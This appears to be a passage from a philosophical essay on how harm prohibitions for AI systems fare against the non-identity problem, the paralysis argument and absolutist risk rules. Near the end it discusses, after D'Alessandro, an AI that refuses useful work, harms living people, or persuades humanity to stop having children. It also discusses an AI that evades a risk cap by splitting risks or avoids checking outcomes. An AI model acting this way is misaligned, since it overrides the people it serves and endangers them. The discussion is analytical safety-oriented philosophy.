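Parfit objected that this doesn't explain what is wrong with the act. We can say that "the people of 2300" are worse off, but no familiar moral principle turns this into a complaint on behalf of the people who actually live then. David Wasserman adds that, to the person who exists, the difficulty may seem a "perfectly acceptable price to pay" for a life they couldn't have had without it. Hare's definition shows that the AI could have done better, but it is less clear that this makes Nadia a victim.

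For a designer, the choice of description is an equally serious problem. A couple's first child is one person, but the people of 2300 are billions, so the designer has to decide how to summarise their lives. Suppose the cheap lining makes only 1 per cent of them ill, with a score of 50, and saves enough money to raise everyone else from 80 to 81. The average is then

0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 81 = 80.69.

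This is higher than 80, so on average the people of 2300 are better off, and the ban no longer protects Nadia. It would protect her if the designer compared "the sickest people of 2300" instead. The designer could justify that choice by a special concern for people who are badly off, but the definition of harm doesn't include that concern.

Averages can also make an act look harmful when it isn't worse for anyone. If 8 billion people would score 80 under either of two policies, and the second also adds 2 billion people who score 60, the average under the second falls to 76. A ban based on the average would forbid the second policy, even though the extra people have good lives.

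### Boonin's challenge

Boonin has also argued that the people who see a wrong in these cases carry the burden of proof. Mogensen presents the argument through Hiroko, a woman with an infection. Like Wilma, she will have a blind child if she conceives now and a different, sighted child if she waits. Most people think she ought to wait. But if waiting meant having no child, most would allow her to have the blind child, and if she could only have a sighted child or none, they would allow her to have none. On this argument, people who think she ought to wait must explain why she may not choose the blind child over the sighted one, given that she may choose the blind child over no child, and no child over a sighted one.

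Mogensen agrees that it would be better for Hiroko to wait, but doubts that she is obliged to. He also admits that the argument isn't a proof, because permission doesn't always carry over in this way. You may break a lunch appointment to risk your life saving a stranger, and you may play video games instead of risking your life, but it doesn't follow that you may break the appointment to play video games. Mogensen asks for an explanation of why Hiroko's choices should also be an exception, and he sees no satisfactory one.

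Suppose Hiroko's child will be blind if she conceives now. Harman's account has trouble explaining why the alternative matters. If blindness is a harm, she harms the child equally whether the alternative is a sighted child or no child, so Harman has to claim that the benefits cancel the harm when the alternative is no child. Hare's definition does better because it compares whoever fits the description "Hiroko's child" in each outcome. If the alternative is no child, nobody fits that description in the other outcome, so there is nothing to compare. If the alternative is a sighted child, "Hiroko's child" is worse off if she conceives now. This matches most people's judgements, though Parfit could still say that a definition can match our judgements without explaining them.

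The argument is also less convincing for an AI than for Hiroko. People allow her to remain childless partly because they think she should decide whether to have children. Mogensen stipulates that either choice would be equally good for her, but she would still have the right to decide, and an AI choosing pipes has no such right. In the AI's case, the step that corresponds to having no child is leaving the world of 2300 empty instead of full of healthy people, and few people would say the AI may do that.

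### Whom each proposal protects

The table applies the proposals to Tomas and to the original version of Nadia's case, in which everyone in 2300 is ill. For Hare's proposal, it assumes that the inherited disease is common enough to lower the average.

| Proposal | Does the AI harm or wrong Nadia? | Tomas? | Future people it adds to the protected class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiffrin and Harman | Yes | Yes | Everyone an act causes to suffer, perhaps including every child |
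| Rivera-López's threshold | Only if a score of 50 is below normal | Only if a score of 50 is below normal | People whose quality of life is below the normal level, even if their lives are worth living |
| Hanser | Yes | No | People made ill or injured by something the act set in motion |
| Woodward's rights | Yes, unless she would waive the right | Only if there is a right to be born healthy | People whose rights the act violates |
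| Floris | Yes, unless living people have equally weighty needs | The same | People likely to exist, with weaker rights |
| Kumar | Yes, even if the lining had never failed | Yes, if the risk was unjustified | Anyone in a position that the act exposes to unjustified risk |
| Hare | Yes, if "the people of 2300" are worse off | The same | Whoever fits the chosen description |

The agreement about Nadia is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the proposals share an assumption. Kumar and Hare both treat Nadia as someone who fits a general description, and Floris relies on Kumar for his answer about identity. If Parfit is right that a description can't give a particular person a complaint, his objection applies to all three. It would not apply to the accounts of Shiffrin, Harman and Hanser, or to a right against poisoning, since these are based on something that happens to Nadia herself.

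## Whether a ban that covers everyone leaves any act permitted

To protect Nadia, a designer could forbid an AI to cause anyone illness, injury or death, whether or not the victim had a better alternative. But an AI that changes who is born causes a great many injuries and deaths indirectly, through what those people go on to do. In their paralysis argument, MacAskill and Mogensen use effects like these to show that a ban on harm may permit almost nothing.

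### The paralysis argument

Suppose a child exists only because someone drove to the shop for milk, and that child grows up, learns to drive and has accidents. According to figures that MacAskill and Mogensen cite, the average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in 1,000 are fatal, so a hundred motorists will be involved in about one fatal accident. As more people come to owe their existence to the trip, it leads to more deaths that would not otherwise have happened. It also prevents deaths, because some dangerous drivers are never born, and nobody has any reason to expect it to lead to more deaths than it prevents, or fewer.

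A consequentialist can let these remote harms and benefits cancel out and decide based on the milk. Deontologists usually accept two principles that prevent this. According to the doctrine of doing and allowing, the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing an equal harm. Under the harm-benefit asymmetry, the reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons to benefit them by the same amount.

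A case from the philosopher Philippa Foot shows why the argument needs both principles. A driver is hurrying to save five people from the tide and can reach them in time only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think the driver must not go on. The doctrine of doing and allowing explains why killing the one is worse than letting the five die. But the driver would also be actively saving five people, so we need the harm-benefit asymmetry to explain why saving them doesn't justify the killing.

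Saving people yourself might also count for more than letting someone else save them, which would help to restore the balance. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this idea with another case, in which you can use a vial of medicine to save one person or let somebody else use it to save five. You should obviously let the other person have it, so saving someone yourself carries little or no extra weight.

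Some invented weights show how the argument works. Suppose each death an agent causes counts as −10, each death it allows counts as −1, and each life saved counts as +1 whoever saves it. If 1,000 deaths and 1,000 rescues eventually follow either from the drive or from staying at home, the totals are

driving: 1,000 × (−10) + 1,000 × 1 = −9,000

staying at home: 1,000 × (−1) + 1,000 × 1 = 0.

Neither the milk nor the direct benefits of most other things people do can make up the difference, so the agent should do as little as possible.

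MacAskill and Mogensen support this with a thought experiment called the Dice of Fortuna. A sealed box contains two enchanted dice with an unknown number of sides. If you shake the box and the dice land below their average total, you save a life. If they land on or above it, you kill someone. Either way, you get a dollar. They think a deontologist has to leave the box alone, because neither the dollar nor the chance of saving a life makes up for the chance of killing someone. They argue that driving to the shop is very similar.

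They think the conclusion is absurd and that deontologists must therefore give something up, not that people should stay at home. Nye's *Chaos and Constraints* (2014) had drawn a similar conclusion from the sensitivity of the weather. Even a hermit who only tends a garden would disturb the air enough to cause and prevent deadly storms, so a constraint on harm would forbid the hermit to grow food.

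### Whether the non-identity problem limits the harm

The narrow prohibition may seem to avoid paralysis because it mainly protects necessary people. If such people soon become scarce, the total remote harm to them stops growing, and an act's foreseeable benefits may outweigh it.

MacAskill and Mogensen reply that many deontologists reject the comparative account anyway. For example, it is hard to explain on that account why you shouldn't sell weapons to a dictator who will murder civilians with them. If you refuse, the dictator will buy the same weapons from a competitor, so your sale leaves the victims no worse off. This reply works against a designer who gave up the comparative account to protect Nadia, but not against one who kept it.

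They also reply that necessary people won't become scarce for hundreds or thousands of years. But on the faster estimates, the last necessary people would die only a little over a century after a powerful AI acts.

But an AI whose effects spread quickly also disturbs the lives of existing people sooner. A delay of a few seconds can put a different pedestrian in front of the same car, long before any new driver grows up. Suppose the AI soon changes who dies in nearly every American road accident. About 100 people a day die on American roads, so over 20 years it would kill some 730,000 people who would otherwise have survived, and save about as many. Most of them would be necessary people, since they were already alive when the AI acted. A strict narrow prohibition that counted these deaths would forbid the AI to bury waste near Mira's town, but it would also forbid every other site. So the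 prohibition can leave the AI no permitted act even when it is too weak to protect Mira from the waste.

A moderate prohibition permits more acts. With the weights above, and counting only those road deaths, an act would have to save more than 6.57 million lives to be permissible. Changing the railway timetable wouldn't meet that standard, but a cure for a common disease might. If it took thousands of years before no necessary people were left, the harms would keep growing and even the cure might not be permissible. The objection from the non-identity problem is therefore stronger for a fast-acting AI than for a driver, but it mainly helps to justify acts that do enormous good.

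### Leaving out remote or unintended harm

Lenman suggested that people can ordinarily disregard effects that even a very conscientious person couldn't foresee, but it is hard to say which effects those are. If they are the ones whose probability falls below some threshold, it would be permissible to press a button that brings you a small benefit and has a chance just below the threshold of killing one person. MacAskill and Mogensen ask what you should do if you then learn that the button has the same chance of killing a million people. You clearly need to reconsider, even though the probability hasn't changed.

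They also deny that a chain of events can be too complicated for its outcome to count as something you did. An illusionist shows you a box containing a machine with millions of hidden parts and tells you that pressing a button will kill the person in the middle of the front row. If you press it, you have killed that person, even though nobody knows how the machine works.

In *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), Chappell discusses David O'Brien's suggestion that deontologists could limit their constraints to harms the agent intends or uses as a means, a limit close to the traditional doctrine of double effect. The driver who goes to buy milk doesn't intend any of the deaths that follow, so those deaths would weigh no more than the lives the trip saves. Chappell expects many deontologists to find this too permissive, because it would also allow Foot's driver to run over the person on the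 path. He suspects that the usual intuitions about doing harm respond mostly to how vivid the victim is. If so, those intuitions may be unreliable even when the victim is standing in front of us.

Nye had already argued against limiting constraints to intended harm. Suppose you can save five people from organ failure either by taking one healthy person's organs or by driving medicine to them along a road where you would run over four people. Under a constraint on intended harm, you should drive, killing four people instead of one. Nye calls avoiding a bad intention a "preposterously narcissistic" reason for the three extra deaths.

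For Nadia, this limit would remove most of the protection that the broader definitions of harm gave her. The AI that chose the cheap pipe lining did not intend to make anyone ill. Her disease is a side effect, so the AI would only have to weigh it against the savings. The constraint would still stop an AI from hurting people as a means to an end, but polluters seldom do that.

### Acts that raise nobody's risk

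Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, offers a more promising limit, based on how an act affects each person's risk beforehand. If the act doesn't raise anyone's risk of suffering harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. As far as anybody can tell, driving to the shop makes no distant person more likely to die young, so the driver has no special reason to stay at home. Unruh doesn't think the harms in the paralysis argument are too remote to matter. D'Alessandro thinks Unruh's response to the argument is the correct one.

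It also suggests a difference between the Dice of Fortuna and the drive. We naturally imagine the dice saving someone in danger and killing someone healthy. Shaking the box would then raise the risk of death for healthy people, and Unruh's exemption wouldn't apply. The remote effects of a drive don't divide people into those in danger and those who are healthy. If the dice were as likely to save any given person as to kill them, Unruh's view would seem to allow you to shake the box, which some people will still find hard to accept.

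On a related defence, an act is justifiable to everyone if, judged beforehand, it is at least as good for each person as any alternative and better for someone. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with a case from Frances Kamm, in which a community is considering an ambulance whose on-board AI will prevent it from braking for a pedestrian whenever stopping would lead to more deaths among the patients inside.

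Suppose six residents know that one day five of them will be in the ambulance and one will be in its way, but not which one. An ordinary ambulance would stop and the five patients would die, so each resident has a five in six chance of dying. With the special ambulance, which doesn't stop, that chance falls to one in six. Buying it is in every resident's interest, but MacAskill and Mogensen think doing so would be wrong, for the same reason that Foot's driver must stop.

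One could object that the community is using the machine to do what it wouldn't allow a human driver to do. One answer is that the residents might want the ambulance for other reasons, such as its efficiency, and that buying it would seem wrong even if the law required every vehicle to drive itself.

The case is a problem for Unruh's view too, since buying the ambulance raises nobody's risk. It is less of a problem if the on-board AI also has to obey the ban. When the ambulance approaches a particular pedestrian, driving on would raise that person's risk of death to near certainty, so the ban would require the AI to brake. MacAskill and Mogensen's version rules this out by treating the purchase as the only choice that a morally responsible agent makes.

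Unruh's test seems to give the right results for Nadia and the railway timetable, provided we judge the risks as Roberts does. Only the cheap lining gives Nadia any chance of existing with the disease, so it raises her risk and the constraint applies in full. The new timetable changes which people will exist without making any particular person more likely to suffer. An act that increased the number of births would be harder to classify, because it would give each possible person a greater chance of existing and so of being in pain.

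Better forecasts would narrow the exemption. A human planner can't tell which pedestrians will die because of a new timetable. An AI that could identify even some of them would know that it was raising those people's risk, and the constraint would apply again. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* describes a similar difficulty, that theories which judge moral principles by people's prospects beforehand give moral significance to irrelevant information about who people are. The designer could tell the AI to ignore some of its forecasts, but the AI would then have to proceed knowing that it was about to cause a particular person's death.

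### A duty to improve the distant future

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different solution. The argument compares an act's small, immediate benefits with its enormous remote effects. But someone who works to prevent human extinction aims at remote benefits, which could be large enough to justify the accidental harms. MacAskill and Mogensen cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that lowering the risk of extinction or a comparable catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives.

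This would allow people to act, but only for the sake of the distant future. Buying milk would be permissible only as part of a life devoted to that purpose. MacAskill and Mogensen acknowledge that this is extraordinarily demanding. They point out that consequentialism requires much the same, so deontologists would have to stop criticising it as too demanding.

Working for the distant future may not escape the argument either. Any act that makes a long future more likely also makes the suffering in that future more likely. If harms count ten times as much as benefits, it seems the future would have to contain more than ten times as much benefit as harm before an agent could help bring it about, and nobody knows whether it will contain that much.

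The answer is also awkward for AI designers. The point of a ban on harm was to limit what a powerful system does, but on this view the system may act only if it tries to shape the whole future of humanity, the kind of ambition a cautious designer would want to rule out.

### What an AI might conclude

D'Alessandro considers what an AI might do if it accepted reasoning of this kind instead of treating it as a puzzle. It might refuse to do anything useful or, more seriously, come to favour a future with few or no people.

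Every life contains some pain, so if harms weigh far more than benefits, creating someone is wrong unless the good in their life is many times greater than the bad. If harms count ten times as much as benefits, a life with eight times as much good as bad scores 8 − 10 = −2. The philosopher David Benatar, who argues that it is wrong to have children, thinks most lives are very bad. D'Alessandro's version of the argument doesn't assume this, and it can imply that it is wrong to create lives that nearly everyone would call happy. Another version counts the harm that people do to others.

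A deontologist would normally say that the constraint is *agent-relative*, so it limits only the agent's own acts. An AI that thought having children was wrong would then refuse to help people have them but would not interfere with those who did. D'Alessandro doubts that this removes all the danger.

An agent-relative rule also covers the AI's own future acts. If the AI expects people to use it, or copies of it, to help create vast numbers of new beings, it may have a reason to stop them now. Some deontologists think an agent should break a rule once if this prevents it from breaking the same rule more seriously later. An AI that agreed could regard even grave harm to living people as the lesser wrong, because the number of future beings might be so much larger. Other deontologists don't allow this trade, and an AI that agreed with them would have to look for means that its rules permit.

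Even an AI that never broke its own rules might prefer that people follow them too. It would be odd to believe that killing is terribly wrong for oneself but not care at all how much others kill. The AI could then try to persuade people to have no more children, to prevent future killings. D'Alessandro argues that if a superhumanly persuasive system convinced humanity to die out, the result would be a catastrophe even though people had agreed to it.

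Common moral theories leave these possibilities open, but D'Alessandro doesn't claim that a particular AI would follow them. Most people who found that their principles favoured extinction would decide that something was wrong with the principles. He thinks we can't rely on an AI to do the same, although one trained to imitate ordinary moral judgements might.

Reducing the extra weight on harm would solve only part of the problem. If harms counted twice as much as benefits, creating the life with eight times as much good as bad would be permissible. The trip to buy milk would still be forbidden, because it remotely causes as many deaths as it prevents, so any extra weight on harm makes the harm outweigh the benefit. D'Alessandro adds that as the weights get closer to equal, the theory becomes harder to distinguish from consequentialism.

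### Absolute limits and small risks

A designer might instead add an absolute ban on killing to some other moral theory. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, argues that such limits would be a useful safeguard. An AI that concludes it ought to kill millions of innocent people is much more likely to have gone wrong than to have discovered a good reason.

It is hard to decide how the ban should treat risk. Forbidding every act that might kill someone leaves the AI unable to do anything, while forbidding only acts that are certain to kill allows the AI to take terrible risks. A fixed probability threshold has the same fault here as in the button case, because it treats a small chance of one death like the same chance of a million deaths.

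Barrington proposes that the AI calculate the expected number of killings for each act and round it. If it rounds to the nearest 0.1, a 1 per cent chance of killing one person gives 0.01, which rounds to zero, so the AI can decide based on the benefits. A 1 per cent chance of killing 1,000 people gives 10, and no benefit can justify the act if a safer option exists. When every option breaks the ban, the AI picks the one with the lowest rounded number. It would choose a thousand deaths over human extinction, whereas a simple threshold forbids both without ranking them.

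Rounding has strange effects. In one of Barrington's examples, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in place, pulling the trigger kills Amber, but not pulling it leads to many other deaths. If another chamber is in place, pulling the trigger only frightens her. The risk to Amber rounds to zero, so Ronnie ought to pull the trigger. Yet if he checked which chamber was in place, he ought not to pull the trigger, whatever he found. Barrington accepts this result and doesn't think it makes Ronnie irrational. But an AI built this way would sometimes have a reason not to check what its act would do.

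An AI could also get around the ban by splitting a large risk into many small ones. Suppose a chatbot sends a billion replies a week, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a death. Each reply's risk rounds to zero, but together the replies kill about one person a week. Barrington suggests making the rounding stricter as the agent uses up its allowance of risk. With a total allowance of 0.05 expected deaths, the chatbot would have to stop after 50 million replies.

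Barrington gives a drive to the supermarket as an example of a risk small enough to ignore, which works if the only danger is hitting someone on the way. If the AI also counts the hundreds or thousands of deaths in MacAskill and Mogensen's argument, no sensible rounding will remove them, and the ban will again require it to stay at home. Rounding can therefore help only if the designer has another reason to leave those deaths out.

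Unruh's test could leave some acts permitted. An AI that combines it with an absolute ban on causing serious illness may change the railway timetable, since the change raises nobody's risk as far as the AI can tell. It may not choose the cheap pipe lining, because the expected number of people made ill is in the millions, even though each possible victim has almost no chance of existing.
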